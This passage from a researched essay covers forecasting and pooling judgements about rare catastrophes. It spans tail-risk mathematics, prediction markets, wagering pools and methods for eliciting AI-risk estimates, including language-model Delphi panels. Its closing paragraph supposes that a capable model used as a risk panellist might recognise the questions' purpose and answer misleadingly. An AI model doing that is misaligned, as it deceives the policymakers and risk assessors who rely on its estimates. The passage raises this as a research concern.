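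| Share of real threats caught | Share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, superforecasters | Same share, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this view, the two programmes are complementary. Taleb wants society to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer catastrophes, while Tetlock wants to improve that trade-off. How many false alarms to accept is a value judgement for policymakers, and better forecasters help whatever they decide.

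The rarity of catastrophes weakens this argument in practice. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible threats are real, and policymakers want to catch half of them. At the skill levels in the table, superforecasters would raise about 1,600 false alarms to catch those five, and ordinary forecasters would raise about 3,100. Halving the false alarms would save a lot of money, but superforecasters would still raise about 320 false alarms for each real threat they caught. The calculation also assumes that superforecasters keep their advantage on rare events, which nobody had tested.

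Finally, Tetlock and colleagues argued that precaution itself depends on unstated probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors had conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous, and had limited their argument to fat-tailed processes that threaten whole systems. But someone still has to decide which of these threats are too unlikely to act on. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Society doesn't have the resources to prepare fully for every possible catastrophe, so it has to rank them, partly by how likely they seem.

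They also conceded that there were good statistical reasons to expect their training methods to help less as events became rarer, and perhaps eventually not at all. They agreed that researchers should ask for a full distribution of the death toll of a war between China and the United States, and use a different score, such as the log score.

### Taleb's answer

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, replied with a formula. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the harm exceeds *x*. The expected harm from outcomes above a threshold *K* is

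*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x* from *K* to infinity.

A forecaster who estimates *P*(*K*) supplies the first term. The second can be much larger, and with a tail exponent of 1.15 it is 6.7 times as large. But the first term is still a minimum for the total, so they go too far in concluding that skill at predicting *P*(*K*) gives no information about the expected harm. If there is a 2% chance of more than a million deaths, the expected toll is at least 20,000. Someone who also had a good independent estimate of the tail exponent *a* could multiply that minimum by *a*/(*a* − 1) to get the total. However, few people could say whether the exponent is 1.15, which gives a multiple of 7.7, or 1.3, which gives 4.3.

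Their new result concerns the other direction, how errors in probabilities produce errors in sizes. The level of harm exceeded with probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(−1/*a*). If *a* is 3, halving the probability raises that level by 26%. If *a* is 0.5, it quadruples the level. When the estimate of *p* could be very close to zero, the average error in the level can be infinite even though the error in the probability is small. This is a serious problem when estimating the size of a one-in-a-thousand loss. It doesn't affect a binary contract in the same way, because the contract fixes the threshold and only the probability has to be estimated.

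Taleb, Richman and colleagues put the exponents for wars and pandemics well below 1. The formula then gives an infinite average, and they say that forecasts of extreme conflicts are incompatible with probability theory. The real average is finite because the number of people alive limits the death toll, but it is still hard to estimate because it depends almost entirely on the very largest events, which nobody has observed. If the exponent is 0.5 and no event can kill more than 8 billion people, events that kill more than 1,000 would kill 5.7 million on average. If the limit were 4 billion, the average would be 4 million.

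They also denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and said it meant the opposite. The paper's warning about hedging supports Taleb on that point. But a forecast that is useless as a hedge can still help someone decide whether to act.

They also asked for evidence of practical benefit. If the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea changed from 15% to 17%, it would matter only to someone whose decision threshold lay between those two figures, which is not the case for most people. Tetlock and colleagues had used an example with a larger change, in which a president learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%. That change could affect far more decisions. Each side also asked why the other had not proved itself with money, but this does not resolve the mathematical dispute.

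The answer is weakest on unstated probabilities. Taleb, Richman and colleagues say that society should respond to the shape of the whole distribution and the process that produces it, and that understanding these is not forecasting. This might distinguish pandemics from car accidents, but it doesn't tell a government with a limited budget how to divide its spending between pandemics and war, since both are fat-tailed. Tetlock's side has no evidence that its methods work on the rare events where the spending decisions are hardest.

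### A ladder of thresholds

Both sides agree that a single yes-or-no question doesn't capture how large a disaster is. One compromise is to ask several questions at rising thresholds, as Kalshi does for inflation. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that the harm exceeds *x*, the expected harm is the integral of *P*(*x*) over all *x* from zero upwards, so each contract's price gives one point on the curve to integrate.

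Suppose an industrial accident is certain to cause at least $1 million of damage, and the chance that damage exceeds *x* million dollars is 1/*x*^1.15. The expected damage is $7.7 million. If prices were accurate, a contract that pays $1 if damage exceeds $10 million would cost 7.1 cents. The same contract would cost 0.50 cents with a threshold of $100 million and 0.035 cents with a threshold of $1 billion.

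If every loss above $1 billion counts as exactly $1 billion, those three prices narrow expected damage only to between $2.4 million and $20.9 million. The correct figure is $5.3 million. Ten contracts, with thresholds that double from $2 million to about $1 billion, narrow the range to between $3.9 million and $7.5 million. Drawing a smooth curve through the prices would narrow it further.

A capped proportional contract avoids this uncertainty. If it pays $1 for damage of $1 billion or more, and proportionally less for smaller amounts, its correct price is 0.53 cents, which corresponds directly to $5.3 million. But a single price can't show how the risk is spread, because it would be the same if everyone knew the damage would be exactly $5.3 million. An exchange could recover the spread by selling a separate proportional contract for each layer of damage, paying nothing at the bottom of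 the layer and $1 at the top.

| Layer of damage | Part of the expected damage | Price of a $1 proportional contract |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | $1.00 million | $1 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $1.95 million | 21.6 cents |
| $10 million to $100 million | $1.38 million | 1.5 cents |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $0.98 million | 0.11 cents |
| Above $1 billion | $2.37 million | No contract |

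The contracts account for 69% of the expected damage. The other 31% comes from damage above their highest threshold, even though the chance of exceeding that threshold is only about 1 in 2,800.

How much a ladder misses depends mainly on the tail exponent. If the top threshold is *H* times the minimum damage, the missing share is 1/(*a* × *H*^(*a* − 1)). For a ladder that stops at 1,000 times the minimum, it is:

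| Tail exponent | Share of expected damage above the top threshold |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 2.1% |
| 1.15 | 31% |

A ladder is therefore a good answer to Taleb for moderately fat tails. He is right that copying an open-ended payoff with binary contracts would take an infinite series of them, but when the exponent is 2, the contracts beyond the first few are worth almost nothing. His objection is serious when the exponent is 1.15, because the ladder in the example would have to reach about $186 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, to reduce the missing share to 5%. If the exponent is 1 or less and damage has no maximum, the expected damage is infinite, so no ladder captures any definite share of it.

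Someone could try to estimate the missing part by extending the curve beyond the last two prices. In the example, the prices at $100 million and $1 billion give the correct exponent, 1.15, and the correct estimate, $2.37 million. But if the $1 billion contract cost 0.045 cents instead of 0.035, the implied exponent would be 1.05 and the estimate would quadruple to $9.6 million. Real prices near zero have errors much larger than this hundredth of a cent. Larger contracts would reduce the rounding error, since one that paid $10,000 would cost about $3.50, but fees and the cost of tying up money would still distort the price.

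A sponsor can also use a ladder to score forecasters without running a market. The sponsor multiplies each forecaster's Brier penalty at every threshold by the gap between that threshold and the one below, then adds up the results. The total is an approximate CRPS up to the top of the ladder. It is proper, and it cannot exceed the top threshold, so the payments can fit within a fixed budget. Extra weight on the high thresholds would make forecasters take them more seriously. But the score doesn't depend on forecasters' beliefs about outcomes above the top threshold, so it gives them no reason to think about those outcomes.

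Taleb prefers an insurance contract or option whose payoff keeps growing with the harm. In principle, this covers the missing 31%. But he notes that the seller of such a contract can go bankrupt, and a disaster beyond the top of the ladder is the kind most likely to bankrupt her. The buyer can then recover only what the seller's assets cover.

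## Combining forecasts when one is far from the rest

Suppose five people put the chance that a dam will fail within ten years at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 40%, and the town below it needs a single forecast. The mean is 9.2%, the median is 2%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.0%.

The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five forecasts' odds, converted back into a probability. A 40% forecast, for example, has odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Averaging the five log-odds gives the same answer, so this method is also known as the logarithmic pool. It reduces the influence of the 40% forecast, but a single forecast near zero can dominate the result.

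| Method | Original five | One 1% becomes one in a million | One 1% becomes 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.0% | 0.49% | 0% |

If one person says 0%, the combined forecast is 0% whatever the other four say, because zero odds make the product zero. An organiser can prevent this by raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%. The last entry would then be 1.9%, so the choice of minimum matters a lot.

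### When the 40% is right

The fifth person may have typed 40 instead of 4, misread the question, or exaggerated to win a prize based on rank. In those cases the best answer is probably close to 1.5%, the average of the other four. But if she is the only one who has read the latest inspection report, the best answer is close to 40%, even if 20 people who haven't read it say 1% or 2%. The organiser's best option is to ask for her reasons.

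If nobody can ask her, choosing a method amounts to guessing how reliable she is. Let *r* be the chance that her 40% is correct, and assume that the correct figure is otherwise 1.5%. The pooled probability should then be 1.5% plus *r* times 38.5%. The mean is right if *r* is 20%, the logarithmic pool if *r* is about 4%, and the median if *r* is about 1%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean in a similar case, where one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener doesn't know which to trust.

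The five people may also each know something different. If their evidence is independent, the organiser should start with the odds that everyone held beforehand and multiply them by the factor by which each person's evidence changed those odds. The answer depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
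| 10% | 0.02% |

If everyone started at 1%, nobody has found evidence that the dam is safer than usual, and the fifth person has found strong evidence of danger. If they started at 10%, four people have separately found strong evidence of safety.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that this multiplicative method suits private information and the logarithmic pool suits shared information. They also argue that averaging probabilities can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of finding out what is true. This claim about averaging seems too strong, because the mean is exactly right when one of the five forecasts must be correct and each is equally likely to be.

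### A pooling method for each scoring rule

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each proper scoring rule has a matching way to pool forecasts. A forecaster's stake in the outcome is her reward if the event happens minus her reward if it does not. This equals the slope of the convex curve *G* at her forecast. The matching pool is the forecast whose stake equals the average stake of the panel:

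*G*′(pooled forecast) = average of *G*′(*p*ᵢ).

The stake for the Brier score is 2*p* − 1, which is linear in *p*, so the matching pool is the mean. For the log score, the stake is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the matching pool is the logarithmic pool.

Unless all the forecasts are the same, the matching pool scores better on average than a panel member chosen at random. This expected advantage is the same whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees one as large. The table shows the expected advantage from each way of pooling the five dam forecasts.

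| Pooled forecast | Brier, dam fails | Brier, dam holds | Log, dam fails | Log, dam holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2% | −0.112 | 0.032 | −0.32 | 0.094 |
| Logarithmic pool, 3.0% | −0.093 | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Mean, 9.2% | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1.20 | 0.018 |

Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool does worse than a random panel member if the dam fails. Under the log score, the mean does better than a random panel member whether or not the dam fails, but only slightly better if it holds.

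If the organiser uses the matching pool, the choice of scoring rule therefore also affects how much influence outliers have. Changing a forecast from 1% to 2% moves the mean as much as changing one from 39% to 40%. Changing a forecast from 1% to 0.1% moves the logarithmic pool more than changing one from 40% to 10%, so a lone high forecast has less influence on this pool than on the mean, and a lone forecast near zero has more. For the bounded rule between the Brier and log scores, with α = β = 1/2, the matching pool is 5.4%, and it falls only to 4.5% if one of the 1% forecasts becomes 0%.

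The guarantee is only that a pool will score better than the average member of its panel. This holds even if the panel knows nothing about dams, and it doesn't show that the pool's forecast is accurate. Neyman and Roughgarden also point out that if one forecaster, chosen at random, is correct, the mean is the best report under any proper scoring rule. So someone who prefers the log score could still have good reason to average the probabilities.

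A panel could also use this result to exploit a sponsor who scores and pays each member separately. If all five agreed to report 9.2%, their average Brier penalty would fall by 0.024 whatever the outcome. The sponsor would pay more and never learn that one member's own forecast was 40%. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest choosing the scoring rule that matches the sponsor's preferred method of pooling, so that colluding forecasters would at least report the pooled forecast the sponsor wants.

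### Learning how much weight to give each person

So far, every forecaster has had equal weight. An organiser with many questions can instead adjust the weights after each outcome. The usual measure of success is regret, the organiser's total penalty minus the total penalty from the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight.

For a bounded proper rule and its matching pool, Neyman and Roughgarden proved that small adjustments to the forecasters' weights after each question keep total regret within a constant times √*T*, where *T* is the number of questions. With four times as many questions, this limit doubles, so the limit on average regret per question halves. The result holds even if an opponent chooses the forecasts and outcomes to make the method fail. The proof requires a bounded score so that no single question can add too much regret.

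The log score has no maximum penalty. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with two forecasters. There are 100 questions, and the organiser initially gives the first forecaster at least half the weight. On the first question, the first forecaster gives the event a probability of *e*^−100, the second gives it 50%, and it happens. The logarithmic pool's penalty is at least about 50, while the second forecaster's is 0.7. If the second forecaster then gives 100% to every actual outcome, the organiser can never make up the difference. With more questions, an opponent who sets the forecasts can make the first one correspondingly smaller, so the average regret never approaches zero.

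A guarantee is possible again if every forecaster is assumed to be calibrated. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability of *e*^−100, the event has that probability, so the opponent can no longer make it happen at will. The opponent still controls how the forecasters' errors relate to each other. Under this assumption, expected regret is at most a constant times √*T* × ln *T*, so average regret again shrinks towards zero.

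Approximate calibration is enough, as long as no forecaster understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. A forecaster who gives a possible event a probability of 0% breaks this condition whatever the factor is. For very rare events, there is also little evidence of whether a forecaster meets it. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the assumption partly by citing studies that found neural networks to be calibrated, but the model that Damani and colleagues trained was much less calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

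### Track records

A simpler way to learn weights is to make each forecaster's weight proportional to *e*^(−η*L*), where *L* is her total penalty so far and η sets how fast the weights change. Chen and Vaughan describe the standard guarantee for this method, which assumes penalties between 0 and 1. With five forecasters, the organiser's average penalty exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 0.25 after 100 questions and 0.025 after 10,000.

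The standard η for 100 questions and five people is about 0.13. A single mistake then cuts a forecaster's weight by at most 12% before rescaling. With log penalties and the same η, assigning a probability of one in a million to something that happened would cut the forecaster's weight by 83%, and assigning it 0% would reduce the weight to zero permanently.

In the IARPA tournament's surveys, the algorithm that combined the forecasts gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one. It also gave more weight to people who updated often, spent more time on the site or did well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Atanasov and colleagues found that the full algorithm, including these weights, was only slightly more accurate than a plain average. Selecting better forecasters helped more, as a plain average of the top forecasters had a 15% lower Brier penalty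 than the full algorithm applied to a much larger group of ordinary forecasters.

A forecaster's track record on rare events can take a long time to become useful. If the dam holds, that favours a forecast of 1.5% over one of 40% by 1.6 to 1. If it fails, that favours the 40% forecast by 27 to 1. Five unrelated dams that all hold would count heavily against someone who said 40% for each. But if two people say 1% and 0.1%, each dam that holds favours the lower forecast by only 1.009 to 1.

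### Trimming and extremizing

Trimming means discarding the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. It gives 1.7% for the five dam forecasts, and would still do so if the fifth person had said 3% or 99%. This protects the average from typing errors, but also means that a lone informed person has almost no influence.

Removing forecasts that are far from the average causes a further problem for rare events. If the average is 2%, a forecast of 40% is 38 percentage points away, but a forecast of one in a million is only about 2 points away. A rule based on this distance would remove the high forecast but keep the extremely low one.

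The tournament's algorithm discarded old forecasts, and for ordinary teams it used only the most recent 20% on each question. Neither this practice nor the gain from selecting top forecasters shows whether to exclude a forecaster for disagreeing with the rest.

Extremizing pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. Atanasov and colleagues replace the pooled probability *p* with *p*^*a*/(*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*), which multiplies its log-odds by *a*. They estimated *a* from earlier seasons as 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for top teams. Extremizing makes sense if each person has only part of the evidence, because an average then understates what they know together. The small gain over a plain average came from the whole algorithm, so it is only limited evidence for extremizing itself.

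| Pooled forecast | After extremizing with *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Mean, 9.2% | 3.1% |
| Logarithmic pool, 3.0% | 0.54% |
| Median, 2% | 0.29% |

Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% is risky for rare events because 50% is the wrong reference point. If dams of this kind fail 1% of the time, a pooled forecast of 3.0% means the panel thinks this dam is more dangerous than usual. Pushing the forecast away from 1% by the same factor would raise it to 5.1%, nearly ten times the 0.54% in the table. We can't tell from the tournament whether either adjustment works here, because it left out events that experts thought very unlikely. The Brier score would barely reflect the error, since reporting 0.54% when 3.0% was correct would add only 0.0006 to the expected penalty.

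### A market as a pool weighted by money

If the five people trade with each other, the price also pools their forecasts. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model of traders with logarithmic utility, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If each of the five had $100, the price would settle at 9.2 cents.

The outcome then changes the weights. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula for how much each trader buys implies that a trader's wealth is multiplied by her probability for the actual outcome, divided by that outcome's price. If the dam holds, the fifth trader is left with $66, and the price of an identical contract on a similar dam would be 6.6 cents if beliefs stayed the same. If the dam fails, she has $435 and the price would be 35 cents. The market therefore weights traders by their log scores, except that a trader who gave 0% to a failure that happened would lose all her money instead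 of receiving an infinite penalty.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting traders' beliefs by wealth could make prices more accurate if good forecasters grow richer over time. But most traders' money comes from sources other than forecasting, and a rich newcomer has as much influence as an equally rich trader who earned her money by forecasting well.

With other attitudes to risk, the same five beliefs lead to different prices. Manski's risk-neutral traders spend their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price is 20 cents, because at that price the fifth trader can buy 500 "yes" contracts with her $100, and the other four can buy 125 "no" contracts each at 80 cents. The price would still be 20 cents if the fifth trader put the probability at 21% or 99%.

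Yu, Gao and colleagues (*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, 2022) proved that the price approaches the geometric mean of beliefs when traders with exponential utility trade repeatedly with an automated market maker. They also cite a proof that the price approaches the median belief when risk-neutral traders with limited budgets trade under a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR).

| Traders, with equal money and caution | Price |
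|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, limited budgets, LMSR | 2 cents |
| Exponential utility | 3.0 cents |
| Logarithmic utility | 9.2 cents |
| Risk-neutral, limited budgets, exchange | 20 cents |

The second row leaves out the market maker, which affects the price like a trader whose forecast is the opening price. If an LMSR opened at 50% and had the same risk tolerance as each of the five traders, it would count as a sixth forecast and raise the price to 5.2 cents.

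Wolfers and Zitzewitz's finding that prices usually stay close to the average belief doesn't cover this case, because these beliefs span 39 percentage points instead of ten. The gaps they found between price and average belief were also largest near 0% and 100%.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's argument "something of a red herring", because supporters of markets claim only that prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief. This reply is fair when many similar contracts have resolved. For a single dam, there is no record to check the price against, so it matters whether a price of 20 cents reflects broad concern or one determined buyer.

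### Wagering pools

In a wagering pool, each person reports a probability and stakes some money, and the organiser divides the pot according to their scores. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed one that needs no sponsor. If person *i* stakes *m*ᵢ and earns a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher being better, she receives

*m*ᵢ × (1 + *s*ᵢ − average score),

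where the average is weighted by stakes. The payouts always add up to the pot. Her own score is part of the average, but it always raises her payout by more than it raises the average she has to beat, so a proper score keeps her honest. If each of the five stakes $100 and the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, they receive:

| Forecast | Payout if the dam fails | Payout if it holds |
|---|---|---|
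| 1% | $86.81 | $103.21 |
| 2% | $88.78 | $103.18 |
| 40% | $148.82 | $87.22 |

The fifth person risks $13 to gain $49, much less than in the market with logarithmic utility. Splitting her stake between several accounts would not change her total payout. But four extra accounts would give her five of the nine votes in an unweighted average of forecasts.

The score has to be bounded so that nobody can lose more than her stake. With scores between 0 and 1, the worst possible result is 1 below the average, which gives a payout of zero. Suppose the pool used the ordinary log score, and one of the people who said 1% had instead said one in a million. If the dam failed, her score would be 8.4 below the average, and she would owe $738 on top of losing her $100 stake. The organiser would have to collect that money before it could pay the winners.

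A log score can work if its range is limited and the organiser scales it to fit between 0 and 1. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) gives a version that adds a small constant to every probability before taking logarithms, then adds a second term so that, unlike a log score with a one-sided floor, it remains strictly proper.

Lambert and colleagues' design elicits forecasts but includes no rule for combining them. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) use the stakes as weights to combine language models' forecasts in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. They found two problems with the original payout formula. A risk-neutral participant should stake either nothing or as much as possible, so her stake is a poor measure of how much better she expects to do. The formula also guarantees honesty only if seeing the other forecasts would not change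 her mind.

One wagering mechanism compares each participant with a baseline that depends only on the others, and charges her an amount proportional to the square of her stake. If she expects to beat the baseline by *A* and stakes *w*, her expected profit is *wA* − *cw*², where *c* sets the size of the charge. Her best stake is *A*/(2*c*), which is proportional to her expected advantage. The operator may have to add money, but its maximum loss doesn't depend on the number of participants or the size of their stakes.

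This design can give a dissenter a lot of influence. Suppose the baseline is the plain average of the other four scores, and each of the five forecasters knows the other forecasts but trusts her own. The dissenter expects an advantage of 0.148, and each of the others expects less than 0.04. She would therefore supply half the total stake and raise the pooled forecast to about 21%.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the models learned from past payouts how much to stake. On four sets of questions with known answers and one set of forecasting questions, the method was as accurate as systems that set the weights centrally. A model that often dissented without good reason would lose money and learn to stake less. Learning this from forecasts of dam failures would require many comparable dams.

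## How judgements about AI risks are collected now

Most published estimates of harm from AI come from panels of experts, and the organisers rarely score them or pay them for accuracy. A common format is the Delphi study, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Participants answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons before each new round. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior.

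### A Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, ranging from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts answered only about the risks they said they knew well, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. In later rounds they saw charts of the earlier answers and other experts' anonymous comments, and could revise their figures.

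For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The points on the top level were her probability of a catastrophe. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm of similar scale in one of eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

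| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval for the average | Chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

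The percentages are plain averages. The intervals show how precisely the study measured each average, and individual experts' answers varied much more widely. About 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, and if they all answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

A few high answers could therefore account for much of the average. If four-fifths of the experts had said 8% and the rest 75%, the average and the spread would be almost the same as the real ones, but the median would be 8%. The count of 18 risks might be lower if it were based on medians. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can check this.

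The count also depends on a definition that equates very different harms. American regulators commonly value a life saved at around $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line.

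The 18 risks overlap, so the figures do not imply that disaster is nearly certain. A single AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under several headings. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping risks. The study did not collect estimates of the combined chance.

Saeri and colleagues describe no scoring or payment for accuracy, and they present the figures as summaries of belief. They warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Systems already in use pose some of the risks, such as fraud and loss of privacy, while the estimates for dangerous capabilities depend more on what developers build by 2030.

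### Building an estimate from its parts

An expert who gives one probability for a whole catastrophe has to weigh the attackers, the defences and the damage all at once. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, instead ask about each part separately and let a computer combine the answers. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

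1. Choose the scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, from which they select a few representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each of these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident reports and historical rates.
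4. Choose a test of AI ability that is relevant to each figure, such as a set of hacking exercises.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve the exercises up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the figures into a total by simulation.

The experts in step 5 follow the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises her own, and the organisers combine the revised answers. They repeat this for about five levels of AI ability. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

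To check the expert review of the figures in step 3, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that he could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

In the simulation, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each figure from the range that expert gave, and calculates the total damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of total damage, from which an analyst can read the chance that annual damage will exceed a given amount, such as $1 billion.

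Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 25 attacks a year. An attack must pass three stages, which have a 40%, 25% and 20% chance of success, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. Of the 2,500 attempts, 2% succeed, so the expected damage is $50 million. If the last stage really has a 40% chance of success, the expected damage doubles to $100 million.

The uncertainty in the total depends on how the errors in the six figures are related. In the table, each figure has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its best guess.

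| Errors in the six figures | 90% range for total damage |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | $9 million to $273 million |
| All too high or too low together, by the same proportion | $0.8 million to $3.2 billion |

Even if the errors are independent, the average total is about $85 million, because an error that raises the total by a given factor adds more dollars than an error that lowers it by the same factor removes. Multiplying the best guesses together would leave out this effect.

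Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves any tendency she has to estimate consistently too high or too low, but it does not capture every connection between the values. For example, Murray and colleagues note that more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, which their simulation leaves out. They also say that the method probably underestimates the total for fat-tailed damage, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack and not the variation between attacks. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

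The experts do calibration exercises, but Murray and colleagues describe no score or payment for accuracy. The results can still be challenged, because if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. An analyst can apply the method to a released system by looking up its test results, or to a future system by asking about one that can solve harder exercises. The cyberattack scenarios extend about 12 months ahead.

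### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, so Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the human experts with language models. Each panel consists of five copies of the same model, instructed to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence officer. Another copy summarises the answers and arguments between rounds.

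Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers, using three public benchmarks that measure how often AI systems succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the systems and tasks. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other systems |
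|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels relied on knowing which systems they were judging. On Cybench, the correlation between their estimates and the true results was 0.97 with full information, but −0.22 when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmark. The panellists were also overconfident about some results. The ranges they called plausible contained the true result 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

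Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, panels estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. The estimates of the two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Compared with one of those human panels, the GPT-5.1 panel differed by 5.0 points and the Claude panel by 12.8 points.

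The second study concerned ransomware. The language models gave similar probabilities to the human experts but diverged on quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. They also gave much lower figures for the size of a ransom because of a misunderstanding. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but most of the panellists started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. With clearer wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning a question like this is easy with language models, whereas a human panel would have to reconvene.

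The third study concerned melting ice sheets. Both models' estimates of sea-level rise for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

The benchmark results are the stronger evidence, because a human panel can also be wrong. But they show only that the models can predict how AI systems perform on hacking exercises. Predicting how often real criminals will succeed is a different task, and there is no list of correct answers to score the panels against.

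Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five personas are therefore closer to one forecaster answering five times than to five independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

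### What risk modellers see as unsolved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of these methods, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is a coauthor, so some of the criticism is of his own approach.

They say that most current models treat their figures as independent without good reason. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so its chances of succeeding at each rise together. In the ransomware-sized example above, ignoring this could reduce the estimate of a possible loss from billions to a few hundred million. Modelling the connections is hard because their number grows quickly. A model with five figures has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Estimating all of them could add more uncertainty than it removes.

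A risk model built from a handful of scenarios leaves out every other way that harm could occur, so many current models may give only a minimum for the total risk. A minimum can still help a company compare two safeguards, but a regulator needs an upper limit to judge whether a system is safe enough. The scenarios are also usually static, although attackers and defenders change their tactics in response to each other.

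The most basic objection is that nobody has checked the models against the outcomes they are supposed to predict, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of smaller incidents are poor. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much changing the inputs changes the results, and comparing models built in different ways. If two models give different figures for total damage but the same safeguard prevents most of it in both, a decision-maker may not need to know which total is right. But this match would mean little if both models relied on the same mistaken assumption.

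They are also wary of using language models as panellists, because the models are built on the same kind of technology as the systems they would assess. Both could share a bias, and a capable model that recognised the purpose of the questions might give misleading answers. Policymakers may also distrust the estimates even if they are accurate.

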